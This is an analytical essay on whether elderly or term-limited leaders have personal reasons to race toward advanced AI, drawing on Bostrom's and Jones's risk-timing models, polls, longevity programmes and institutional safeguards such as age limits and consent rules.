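Both very slow and very fast safety progress shorten the wait. If the risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, the same person would launch immediately, since waiting would achieve so little. If it fell by 90 per cent a year, they would wait less than two years.

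The next table uses the same starting risk of 50 per cent, falling by a tenth each year, and the same prize of 1,400 years.

| Years left | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 12 | 44% | 1.3 years |
| 8 | 54% | None |

Nearly everyone in the model wants to launch eventually, but a person with 8 years left would launch immediately at a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone. An even larger prize would barely change how long people wait. That depends mainly on how their chance of dying before launch compares with how much safety work reduces the risk in the same time.

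A simpler rule makes it possible to use real death rates. If the prize is very large, waiting a year pays when

(1 − d) × (1 − p′) > 1 − p

where *d* is the chance of dying during the year, *p* is the risk of catastrophe now and *p′* is the risk a year later. In other words, a year's safety work must cut the risk by roughly the chance of dying that year, or a little less.

In the American life table used earlier, a man of 80 has a 5.6 per cent chance of dying within a year, and a man of 40 about 0.3 per cent. If the catastrophe risk is now 20 per cent, the man of 80 gains from waiting a year only if that year's work cuts the risk by at least 4.7 percentage points. For the man of 40, a cut of about a quarter of a point is enough. If the work would cut the risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, the younger man would wait and the older one would not. Even with a politician's lower death rate,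 the older man would need a cut of about 2.6 points.

If success would add only 20 years, however, the year spent waiting is a noticeable part of what the older man has to gain or lose. The required cut falls to about 2.7 points, or about 1 point with a politician's death rate, so an old politician would wait for the same safety work. His impatience therefore depends on believing that success would add much more than a couple of decades.

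The constant death rate in Bostrom's model also overstates the risk that middle-aged people take by waiting. In the model, someone with 40 years left has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, about eight times the actual risk for a man of 40. The best waits for a ruler of 80 and a citizen of 40 therefore differ by more than the table shows.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is usually to reach a system capable of superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly, for some months or a few years, before full release. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects the fastest safety progress just after developers first have such a system, because they can then study the system itself. If tests can show how dangerous it is, developers should base the release date on the results instead of fixing it in advance, releasing the system soon if it keeps passing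 and holding it back if it keeps failing.

### What could hold an old ruler back

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. A ruler of 80 is old but neither poor nor powerless. If he lost his position because of superintelligence, he might find life afterwards only half as good. A successful launch that added 20 years to his life would then be worth 14 of his present years instead of 28, and the highest risk he would accept would fall from 71 to 43 per cent. Restored youth could make up for some or all of that loss.

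Grandchildren can make a larger difference. Suppose he has one grandchild with 60 years left and cares about her life as much as his own. Together they have 68 years left without superintelligence, or 108 if it succeeds and adds 20 years to each life. The highest risk he would accept falls from 71 to 37 per cent. Bostrom thinks that concern for family roughly cancels out across the population, because younger people also want their parents and grandparents to live longer. But it can't cancel out for an individual ruler of 80 who has grandchildren and no living parents. Universal death would also destroy any legacy he hoped to leave.

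Impatience usually makes a leader more cautious about a gamble on longevity, since the risk is immediate and most of the extra years are far away. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the person with 40 years left would wait 11.3 years instead of 9.4. But if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, impatience makes a leader want to launch sooner, because delay postpones the improvement.

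A ruler also has less reason to gamble if he expects life extension without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine would give him 10 of the 20 extra years anyway, he has 18 years to lose and only 10 to gain, and his limit drops from 71 to 36 per cent. Waiting also becomes safer. Bostrom gives the example of people who are confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they would face over ten years at today's death rates.

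If death rates fall to the post-launch level before launch, the best pause in Bostrom's model gets longer, but not dramatically with a 3 per cent discount rate. With a 1.5 per cent rate and a high initial risk, it gets much longer.

### Why a benevolent planner might also accept more risk

A leader who accepts a large risk for the sake of longer lives is not necessarily being selfish. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers a planner who wants the best for everyone, including future generations. AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of human extinction. The planner should use it if the risk is below

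1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, someone who becomes twice as rich gets a quarter as much benefit from the next dollar. The table shows the limits from Jones's 2023 working paper, first for growth alone and then for growth combined with medicine that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

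| γ | Growth alone | Growth and doubled lifespans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7 per cent, because a rich person gains little from getting richer. Extra years don't lose their value in this way, so by the same formula, doubling lifespans with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 per cent.

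Caring more about the distant future makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but much less cautious if it also brings longer lives. In one version with a very low discount rate, the planner would accept a risk of more than 90 per cent. That figure depends partly on assuming that birth rates stay the same, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

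Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that many people disagree. If extinction is worse, the limits on acceptable risk should be lower. Even so, a leader who defends fast AI development by pointing to future cures does not necessarily have a private motive, because a 45-year-old leader who cared about every citizen equally could make the same argument.

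### Objections to the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out what people want. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it fits Bostrom's own remark about the coin flip. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

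Häggström also fears that policymakers will take the calculation literally. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself, since no one fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by pushing the work into military programmes or less careful countries. Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate because Bostrom chose to publish the analysis for existing people first and leave future generations for later.

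Other critics focus on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of universal death could also represent the share of the population that a launch would kill. By the model's measure, killing 97 per cent of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years is therefore no worse than a 97 per cent chance of extinction. Most people would find the first choice monstrous, and the second is arguably worse, since survivors of the first could have descendants. Bostrom has replied that the 97 per cent limit only shows where life expectancy stops rising and does not make the risk acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop.

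Bostrom and his critics disagree mainly over future generations. Bostrom thinks the view that only existing people matter deserves study as one part of ethics, though he does not claim it is correct. He also argues that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. His critics accept this, but point out that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

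Even modest concern for future people has a large effect in the timing model. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, existing people would maximise their average lifespan by launching after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, as one critic proposed, they could wait nearly 22 years. By then the risk would have halved to about 16 per cent, and they could still expect to live about 700 years.

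Critics also complain that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as a world in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else, and assumes that everyone will get the medicine. Both problems matter more to citizens than to rulers, because a head of government can expect to be among the first to receive any new treatment and may expect to be one of the people in charge.

### How near such medicine is

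*U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* (Leslie, 2026) reports that no treatment for ageing has yet been rigorously tested and approved. Drugs and strict diets can lengthen the lives of laboratory animals, in some cases more than doubling them, but people have not yet benefited. Proving that a drug extends human life is hard because a trial that waits for enough participants to die could take 20 years. Regulators also usually judge drugs by their effect on a particular disease. A decade ago, researchers proposed testing whether the diabetes drug metformin delayed several diseases of old age, but they never raised the money to start the trial.

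The $144 million comes from a US government agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which is paying seven teams to prepare for large trials. The teams are looking for a biomarker, a measurable sign that tracks ageing and responds quickly to treatment, as blood pressure does for heart disease. One team plans to give healthy people in their 60s three existing drugs, including rapamycin and the weight-loss drug semaglutide, to see whether they slow physical and mental decline. The programme's manager expects the field to look very different in five years. But the programme's goal is more years of good health, and nobody involved is promising lives of 150 years.

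AI can speed up the search for treatments. In August 2025, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences reported that a specialized AI model had redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory tests on cells, the new versions raised markers of that change more than fiftyfold, but this is still far from a treatment for a man of 80. AI also can't make trial participants age faster, so a reliable biomarker may save more time than a quicker search for drugs. Bostrom himself thinks AI short of superintelligence is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and then more time to reach most people.

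An American man of 80 has only about an even chance of living another eight years, so even fairly fast progress, including medicine developed by superintelligence, may come too late for him. Bostrom's model assumes that the benefits of superintelligence begin at launch. If a treatment that adds 20 years arrives ten years after launch instead, it is worth only about 7 expected years to a man of 80, because only a little more than a third of men that age live to 90. His limit then falls from 71 to about 47 per cent. A man of 40 will very probably still be alive when the treatment arrives, so his limit hardly changes.

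### What rulers have said and funded

On 3 September 2025, just before a military parade in Beijing, a microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about long life. *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that Putin said repeated organ transplants could let people grow younger and "even achieve immortality". Xi replied that people might live to 150 this century. The exchange lasted less than a minute, and Xi laughed at the end.

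It isn't clear that either man was talking about himself. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* reports Xi's forecast as applying to people born this century, which would exclude them both. According to Arab News' *Xi and Putin heard on hot mic*, Putin told reporters later that day that Xi had raised the subject and that Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, used to promote it. In public Putin made the more modest claim that modern medicine gives reason to hope for a significant rise in life expectancy. His idea about transplants is also doubtful, because ageing affects the whole body and repeatedly replacing one organ is unlikely to stop it, as Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) notes.

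Putin's government has put public money into the field. In 2024 it announced a national project, New Health Preservation Technologies, which it said would save 175,000 lives by 2030. The News' *Inside Putin’s $26bn quest for longevity* (2026) describes work on a gene therapy to slow cell ageing, on printing living tissue, and on growing human organs in miniature pigs. Scientists in the programme say they have printed human cartilage and a mouse's thyroid gland, and aim to replace human organs by 2030. NDTV reports that Putin's daughter Maria Vorontsova and his old friend Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist, head the project.

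The $26 billion figure greatly overstates what Russia is spending on ageing itself. A Russian summary, *National Project "New Technologies for Preserving Health"*, lists five parts, only one of them mainly about longevity. Much of the rest is meant to make Russia less dependent on imported drugs and medical equipment. The known sums for ageing research are small. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimates that the state-run Russian Science Foundation has given such projects about €1.8 million since 2021, and Kyiv Post cites a report that Moscow had invested 57 million rubles, about $633,000, in bioprinting and related work.

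The effort has continued in 2026. Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) reports that in November Kovalchuk's institute and a surgical research centre announced a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates. The institute keeps more than 7,000 monkeys, and its scientists are studying how the oldest ones age. The same month, *Putin's daughter wants to "cheat God"* (Navot, 2026) described Vorontsova's plan to help people first reach 85 or 90 and then pass the limits of human biology. A source close to the Kremlin told Meduza in 2024 that the anti-ageing project came from "an obsession amplified by lobbying", so Kovalchuk's influence may explain the project as much as Putin's own hopes do.

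These reports are good evidence that Putin is interested in living longer, but they don't show that this interest has affected his decisions about AI. Neither Meduza nor The News connects the longevity programme with Russia's AI policy. The evidence about Xi is weaker, because it consists of a few sentences of small talk. Better evidence would be a ruler citing life extension when overruling advice to slow down, or moving money from medical research to AI because he thought AI would produce the medicine sooner. Without such evidence, an analyst should not raise the estimated chance of racing just because a ruler talks about living to 150.

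The programme could even be a reason to expect caution from Putin. He is backing transplants, gene therapy and research on monkeys, none of which requires superintelligence. If he believes they will keep him alive for decades, he has more years to lose in an AI catastrophe and less reason to risk one.

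## A worked assessment of an AI race decision

Suppose a head of government must choose between racing a rival to build advanced AI and agreeing with the rival on a slower pace. If he races, advanced AI arrives in 2 years, with a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If they agree to go slower, it arrives in 8 years, with a 2 per cent chance of the same catastrophe. These four numbers are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that both sides keep the agreement, and that if AI arrives safely, everyone still alive gets a treatment for ageing.

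Someone who wants above all to receive that treatment has to be alive when the AI arrives and escape the catastrophe. In the Social Security Administration's life table for American men, an 80-year-old has an 88.6 per cent chance of living two more years. Multiplying that by the 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe gives him a 79.7 per cent chance of getting the treatment if his country races.

| Age now | Alive in 2 years | Alive in 8 years | Gets the treatment if his country races | Gets it at the slower pace |
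| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| 45 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| 74 | 93.6% | 69.4% | 84.3% | 68.0% |
| 80 | 88.6% | 50.3% | 79.7% | 49.3% |

The men of 30 and 45 do better by waiting, and the men of 74 and 80 by racing. Racing becomes the better choice at about 58 for men and at about 65 for women, because women live longer. Bostrom puts the median age of the world's population at a little over 30, so most people are well below the age at which they would benefit from racing.

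With the lower death rate of American politicians, the age above which a politician would race rises from 58 to about 67. A politician of 80 would still race, because he would have an 84 per cent chance of getting the treatment by racing and a 67 per cent chance by waiting.

The next table shows how far each man is from changing his mind. The first column of results gives the arrival date at which he would be indifferent between the two policies, assuming the slower pace still carried a 2 per cent risk. The second gives the highest risk he would accept from racing if the alternative were to wait the full 8 years.

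| Age now | Indifferent if the slower pace takes | Highest acceptable risk from racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 24.3 years | 3.5% |
| 45 | 14.7 years | 4.9% |
| 74 | 4.1 years | 27% |
| 80 | 3.2 years | 44% |

A man of 80 would therefore accept a delay of just over a year beyond the racing date to cut the risk from 10 to 2 per cent, while a man of 30 would accept 22 years. This leaves some room for compromise, since a slower pace that took 3 years instead of 8 would suit all four.

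### The same choice without life extension

If AI brings no treatment for ageing, the calculation has to count years of life instead. A catastrophe takes away the years a person would have lived after it. On survival alone, everyone should choose the slower pace, because racing shortens expected life by about 0.6 years for the man of 80 and about 3.8 years for the man of 30.

AI could still make life better without making it longer, for example by making people richer or healthier. The table shows how much better life would have to be after the AI arrives for racing to be worth the risk.

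| Age now | Expected years lost by racing | Improvement in life needed to justify racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 3.8 | 174% |
| 45 | 2.7 | 85% |
| 74 | 0.9 | 23% |
| 80 | 0.6 | 17% |

The old man still needs the smallest improvement, because he has few years to risk and may not live to enjoy a later one. But 17 per cent is a bigger improvement than it seems. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients value a year of excellent health at most about 9 per cent more than a year in their present state. A head of government, who already has wealth and good doctors, may have even less to gain.

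The result for an old leader therefore depends on the assumption that AI will extend his life. A treatment that added only 2 expected years would make the man of 80 indifferent between racing and not racing, and one that added 5.6 would do the same for the man of 74. For a treatment that added 20 years, the man of 80 would race if he thought AI had more than about a 10 per cent chance of producing it. That threshold rises to about 25 per cent if he has a politician's death rate.

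The case for waiting remains weak even if the medicine arrives well after the AI. If the treatment came ten years after the AI, the man of 80 would have a 23 per cent chance of getting it by racing and only 4 per cent at the slower pace. The gain he needed would rise only from 2 years to about 3.

### A leader who cares about descendants

Concern for one grandchild isn't enough to change the old man's choice when life extension is at stake. Racing raises his own chance of getting the treatment by 30 percentage points and lowers a 30-year-old's by 6.5 points. If he cared about each grandchild as much as himself, he would need five 30-year-old grandchildren before he preferred to wait, and the man of 74 would need three.

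A leader's concern for future generations can outweigh his interest in living longer. The slower pace cuts the chance of human extinction by 8 percentage points. An 80-year-old leader should wait if he values the survival of humanity, or of his own family line, at more than 3.8 times his own chance of a longer life. For a 74-year-old, the threshold is about 2 times. Many people with grandchildren would surely say they value survival that much, though few have had to make such a choice.

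### Replacing survival with office

A leader may care more about power than about living longer, and then the kind of office he holds matters more than his age.

The first case is an elected leader in his last term with just over two years left. Racing can't keep him in office, so the only political gain it offers is credit for the achievement, if he wants it. If he races, he has a 90 per cent chance of presiding over a safe arrival, provided he lives that long. At the slower pace he has no chance, because a successor will be in charge. He would race unless he thought the catastrophe more than 11 times as bad as the credit was good. This motive also depends on exact timing. If the project took two and a half years even with racing, his successor would get the credit either way, and he would have no personal reason to take the extra risk.

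Suppose instead that a leader faces re-election in three years and has an even chance of winning if the country takes the slower pace. If he races, voters will have a year to judge the AI before they vote, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would end their careers as well as his. He gains by racing only if the AI's safe arrival would raise his chance of winning above 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56 per cent. Voters might be grateful enough for that, but not if they had lost their jobs to AI. If the election were one year away, voters would see only the costs of the race, such as higher electricity bills, and he would have a reason to hold back until after the vote.

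The third leader is an autocrat who can't retire safely. Suppose he faces a 2 per cent yearly risk of forcible removal, so his chance of still being in power is 96 per cent after 2 years and 85 per cent after 8. Suppose also that AI would end this risk by giving him better surveillance and more loyal security forces. As in the earlier war example, keeping office is worth 1 to him, quiet retirement 0 and punishment −1, and he has an 80 per cent chance of being punished if he is removed. A catastrophe also counts as −1.

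- If he faces punishment, racing is worth 0.74 and waiting 0.70, so he races.
- If he could retire safely, racing would be worth 0.77 and waiting 0.82, so he would wait.

An autocrat who fears punishment races whenever his risk of removal is above about 1.6 per cent a year, while one with a safe exit races only when it is above 3 per cent. Both results depend on the assumption that AI would protect the autocrat. If he thought it would help his rivals in the army just as much, racing would only add to the danger.

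### AI timelines beside terms of office

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, states the company's aim to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says it has reached its previous goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

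If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin could all still be in power. Xi's current term as state president ends that month. The next American presidential election is eight months later, and Trump's term ends two months after the election. Putin's term ends more than two years after the target date. The slower pace in the example would bring advanced AI in December 2034, when Trump would be 88 and long out of office. Putin would be 82 and could still be president.

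Short timelines matter because they bring the gains within a leader's time horizon. If racing took 14 years and the slower pace 20, neither would produce the gains before the end of a last term with two years left, so a president who wanted credit would have no reason to prefer racing. The 80-year-old man would have a 15 per cent chance of getting the treatment by racing and 2 per cent by waiting. The difference would fall from 30 percentage points to 13, so other considerations, such as his grandchildren's welfare, could more easily outweigh it.

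Building an automated researcher would not by itself cure ageing, and a company may miss its target for building one. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, while keeping them aligned with human intentions. It also says it will slow or stop work that it can't make safe. In the summer of 2026, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident.

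OpenAI's use of its computing power that August suggests how hard an agreed slowdown could be to enforce. When the company restricted work on its Astra model, computing power for that class of model fell by 59 per cent in a week in the part of its training that it analysed. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. An agreement that limited only the most advanced model might slow overall work by much less than the parties expected.

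An analyst needs to know when the leader expects AI to transform medicine. A president who expects it by 2028 has a stronger personal motive to race than one who expects it in 2045, even if both are wrong.

### How fast citizens of different ages want AI

If people followed the first table, Americans over about 60 would want faster AI development and younger ones would want slower development. The surveys support this prediction only for the younger group.

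AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 American adults polled in September said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said too slowly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of 5,119 adults surveyed in February said too fast and 2 per cent too slowly. Since so few people of any age want faster development, a leader who races can't claim to be doing what older citizens ask for.

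The polls disagree about how concern varies with age:

| Survey | Younger adults | Older adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, February 2026: too fast | 61% to 65% in every age group | 61% to 65% in every age group |
| YouGov, May 2026: too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |
| AP-NORC, September 2026: too fast | More concerned (under 30) | Less concerned (60 and over) |
| Fox News: regulation is urgent | 69% (under 30) | 84% (65 and over) |

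The Pew figures by age come from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In YouGov's May poll (2026), older people were clearly more worried about the pace. About three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked again, and 28 per cent of adults under 45 said the pace was about right, compared with 18 per cent of older adults. Fox News found that 88 per cent of voters aged 65 and over would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 66 per cent of those under 30. The September poll is the exception. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or older.

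None of these questions mentioned life extension, which probably explains much of the gap between the model and the polls. Only 17 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, and 29 per cent were not sure. People who expected AI to extend their lives by decades would presumably have been more positive. Bostrom warns that people's stated wishes may not match their narrow interest, because they disagree about the risks, care about their grandchildren or misjudge what would benefit them.

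The surveys therefore show no sign that old age by itself makes people impatient for AI. An 80-year-old ruler who wanted to race for his own survival would be unusual among people his age. His age is therefore weak evidence that he wants this, and his beliefs about AI and medicine would be better evidence.

Opinion on AI varies by party as well as by age. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In May, YouGov found a gap of only 9 points between the parties, compared with 15 points between old and young. Even among Republicans, a leader who races goes against what most people say they want. Fear of voters should restrain a leader who faces re-election, if voters care enough about AI to vote on it.

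### Signs of a personal motive and other explanations

A leader may race for reasons unrelated to his age or term, such as fear of the rival state, a principled dislike of regulation, or pressure from industry. Most of these motives lead to the same speeches, since a leader who privately wanted to live longer would still find it more respectable to talk about national security. His response to changed circumstances is better evidence of his motives than his speeches are.

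| Explanation for racing | Likely response if the rival offered a slowdown that inspectors could verify | What else would change the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of the rival state | Accept | Evidence that the rival is far behind |
| Ideology | Reject binding rules, as he does for other industries | Very little |
| Industry pressure | Follow what the companies want | A change in the companies' position |
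| Short personal horizon | Reject any delay beyond his own date | A longer term, better health or another source of the medicine |

Fear of a rival can make even a young leader race. Bostrom warns that parties to an international pause might cheat by moving their work into secret programmes. Suppose that if the rival cheats, AI still arrives in 2 years, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe because the rival wins the race in secret. A leader of 45, who would otherwise wait, should then race if he thinks the rival is more likely than not to cheat. Anyone who saw only his decision might think he raced because he was impatient, when he did so because he distrusted the rival.

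Several kinds of evidence would point towards a personal horizon:

- The leader changes his position after a diagnosis, an election defeat or the repeal of a term limit, while the rival's programme stays the same.
- He demands results by a date that matters to his own career or health but has no military or technical significance.
- Private records show him asking when a treatment would be ready for someone his age, and then using the answer to set the pace.
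- A successor from the same party, with the same advisers and the same rival, chooses a slower pace because he has more time.

A leader's refusal of a verified slowdown would be especially informative, because it would count against fear of the rival as the motive. The refusal could still reflect ideology, so the analyst would also need to know how the leader treats rules in other fields. Any single sign could easily be a coincidence. For example, a president might set a deadline before an election simply because governments like round dates and good news.

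Trump's stated reason for resisting calls to slow AI development is concern that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders report. In a December 2025 survey described by Balara (2025) in *Fox News Poll*, 2 in 10 voters preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, while 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach.

Industry pressure is a weaker explanation for his position than it once might have been, because leaders of some companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Other businesses, such as chip makers and investors, may still want speed. His public position is consistent with fear of China or a dislike of regulation, but it is not evidence for or against a private interest in living longer or in getting credit before January 2029.

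GZERO Media's *Whoever becomes the leader in [artificial intelligence]* quotes Putin telling students in 2017, when he was 64, that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He said this well before a microphone picked up his remarks on organ transplants. The 2017 remark suggests that he would value a lead in AI whatever he hoped for from medicine, although a leader can have both motives.

No study or documented decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether a leader's age, remaining time in office or hope of a longer life affects how fast he wants to develop AI. The closest work is theoretical. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes, for example, that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as other reasons to hurry but does not examine what any leader has done.

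A statistical test like those on wars and crises will be impossible for a long time, because only a few countries can race and each has had few leaders since the race began. Researchers could instead ask legislators of different ages to choose between a fast and a slow AI programme, first telling a random half of them that experts expect the programme to produce a treatment for ageing. If that information made older legislators much keener on speed but barely moved younger ones, the result would be the first direct evidence that personal time horizons influence such choices.

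## Keeping one person's horizon from deciding the outcome

A country can guard against a leader's private motives without proving what they are. It can bar some people from office, change what happens to leaders after they leave, or require other people to agree before anyone takes an irreversible step. These remedies act on different causes, so one that would reassure a dictator who fears prison may do nothing about a president who wants a triumph before he retires.

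### Upper age limits

An upper age limit addresses the life horizon by excluding people who are unlikely to live to see the later consequences of their decisions. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 79 per cent of Americans favoured a maximum age for elected officials in Washington. In 2024, North Dakota's voters barred people from standing for Congress if they would turn 81 before the end of the term, although the Supreme Court had held in 1995 that states can't add such qualifications.

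The best evidence on war points against age limits, since countries fought less when the older candidate won a close election. The case for an age limit is stronger in a race to advanced AI, but the limit would have to be very low. In the worked example, a male politician who wanted above all to live longer would gain by racing once he was about 67. To keep a president below that age throughout a four-year term, a country would have to exclude everyone over 62. That would rule out many capable people, and surveys don't suggest that most older people want faster AI. Funding ordinary research on ageing might work better, because a ruler who expects to get life-extending medicine anyway has less reason to gamble for it.

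Rulers have also had age limits removed when the limits would have barred them from running again. Uganda's 1995 constitution barred anyone over 75 from becoming president. Parliament deleted the rule in December 2017, when President Yoweri Museveni was 73 and would have been too old to stand at the next election. Djibouti's parliament removed a similar limit in 2025 for President Ismaïl Omar Guelleh, who was 77.

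China's Communist Party had only an unwritten norm that senior leaders aged 68 or older retire at the next party congress. Because the norm was unwritten, Xi Jinping could stay on at 69 in 2022 and keep a 72-year-old general in the Politburo without anyone having to repeal a rule.

The Catholic Church sets an age limit for papal electors but not for the pope. Since 1971, cardinals aged 80 or over have not been allowed to vote for a new pope, but they can still be elected. This reduces the influence of people with short life horizons without excluding good older candidates.

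### A safe place to go

Fear of punishment seems to make leaders who face forcible removal readier to start crises, and an offer of safe retirement can reduce that fear. Whether the offer prevents war depends on its terms. The dictator in the earlier war example has a 0.2 chance of keeping power if he stays at peace and a 0.3 chance if he fights. If other governments promise him safety whatever he does, he still fights, because war gives him the better chance of keeping power. If the promise lapses when he attacks, peace is worth 0.2 to him and war −0.26, so he stays at peace.

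The autocrat in the AI example doesn't have to trust the promise completely. He raced because he had an 80 per cent chance of being punished if he lost power, and he would wait if that chance were below about 44 per cent. A promise with a little less than an even chance of being kept would therefore be enough to make him wait.

International prosecution has made these offers harder to believe. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018) and *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric treats 1998 as the turning point, because that year governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. Before then, rulers responsible for atrocities were about as likely as other rulers to go into exile, but since then they have been only about one-sixth as likely.

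Idi Amin of Uganda lost power in 1979 and died in Saudi Arabia in 2003 without standing trial. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who faced an international arrest warrant in 2011, fought on until rebels killed him.

Krcmaric finds that civil wars last longer when a leader responsible for atrocities has no good way out, but that the threat of prosecution also deters some leaders from committing atrocities. Offering immunity could therefore help end a war now while making later atrocities more likely, and it denies justice to the victims. Excluding the gravest crimes from the offer doesn't solve the problem, since those are the crimes that make a leader most afraid to leave.

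Promises of safety have also proved unreliable. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Argentina's junta passed an amnesty for itself in September 1983, and the newly elected Congress annulled it that December.

A 2020 Russian law gives former presidents lifetime immunity, but a later parliament could repeal it, and it does not bind the International Criminal Court, which issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023. Protection by a powerful state that is not a member of the court is a more convincing guarantee. Bashar al-Assad of Syria got this protection when he fled to Moscow in December 2024, but Putin would have few places to go.

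### Term limits

A term limit stops a ruler from spending decades filling his inner circle with people who will stand by him even after a failed war. Its weakness is the last term, when a leader no longer has to face voters, although the main studies disagree about whether this leads to more disputes or fewer.

A term limit that lets a president return after sitting out a term restores part of the restraint. In the earlier model of peace between two countries, a leader in his last term kept the peace only if he gave each term at least 0.67 times the weight of the one before. In the first of two consecutive terms, the threshold was 0.50. If a leader in his last term had an even chance of returning for one more term after a break, and would lose that chance by attacking, his threshold would fall from 0.67 to about 0.62.

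*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) found that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their allotted time since 2000 tried to stay in office. Most used legal means, usually by amending the constitution. About a third of the attempts failed, mostly because of popular resistance. Term limits are therefore least reliable against a ruler who has already weakened the opposition and the press.

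### Requiring someone else's consent

A consent rule requires a leader to get agreement from a cabinet, a legislature or a regulator before taking an irreversible step. Its main advantage is that nobody has to know which of the leader's horizons is short. An 80-year-old president may have a personal reason to race for AI that most legislators don't share. According to Pew, the median age in the Congress that took office in January 2025 was about 58 in the House of Representatives and 65 in the Senate. Both medians are below the age at which the man in the example would start to gain by racing, assuming he has a politician's death rate.

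Research on dictatorships offers some support for making leaders answerable to others. Jessica Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, found that personalist and military regimes were more likely than democracies to start conflicts, but civilian autocracies in which other members of the elite could punish the leader were not. These regimes also differ in other ways, so the power to punish may not explain the whole gap.

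Requiring other people's consent does not restrain a leader if those people give in. In July 1914, Franz Joseph was unwilling to attack Serbia without the agreement of the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza. Tisza opposed an attack at first but changed his mind within about a week. A leader can also ignore a consent requirement that is only a custom. David Cameron accepted defeat when the British House of Commons voted against airstrikes on Syria in 2013, but Theresa May ordered strikes there in 2018 without seeking its approval first.

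Speed is the usual argument for leaving a decision to one person. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent, because an incoming attack might leave only minutes to respond. A decision about the pace of AI development takes months, so the argument is much weaker. The difficulty is deciding which step should require consent. If a law requires approval only before public release, for example, it won't cover a model that a company or an army uses internally.

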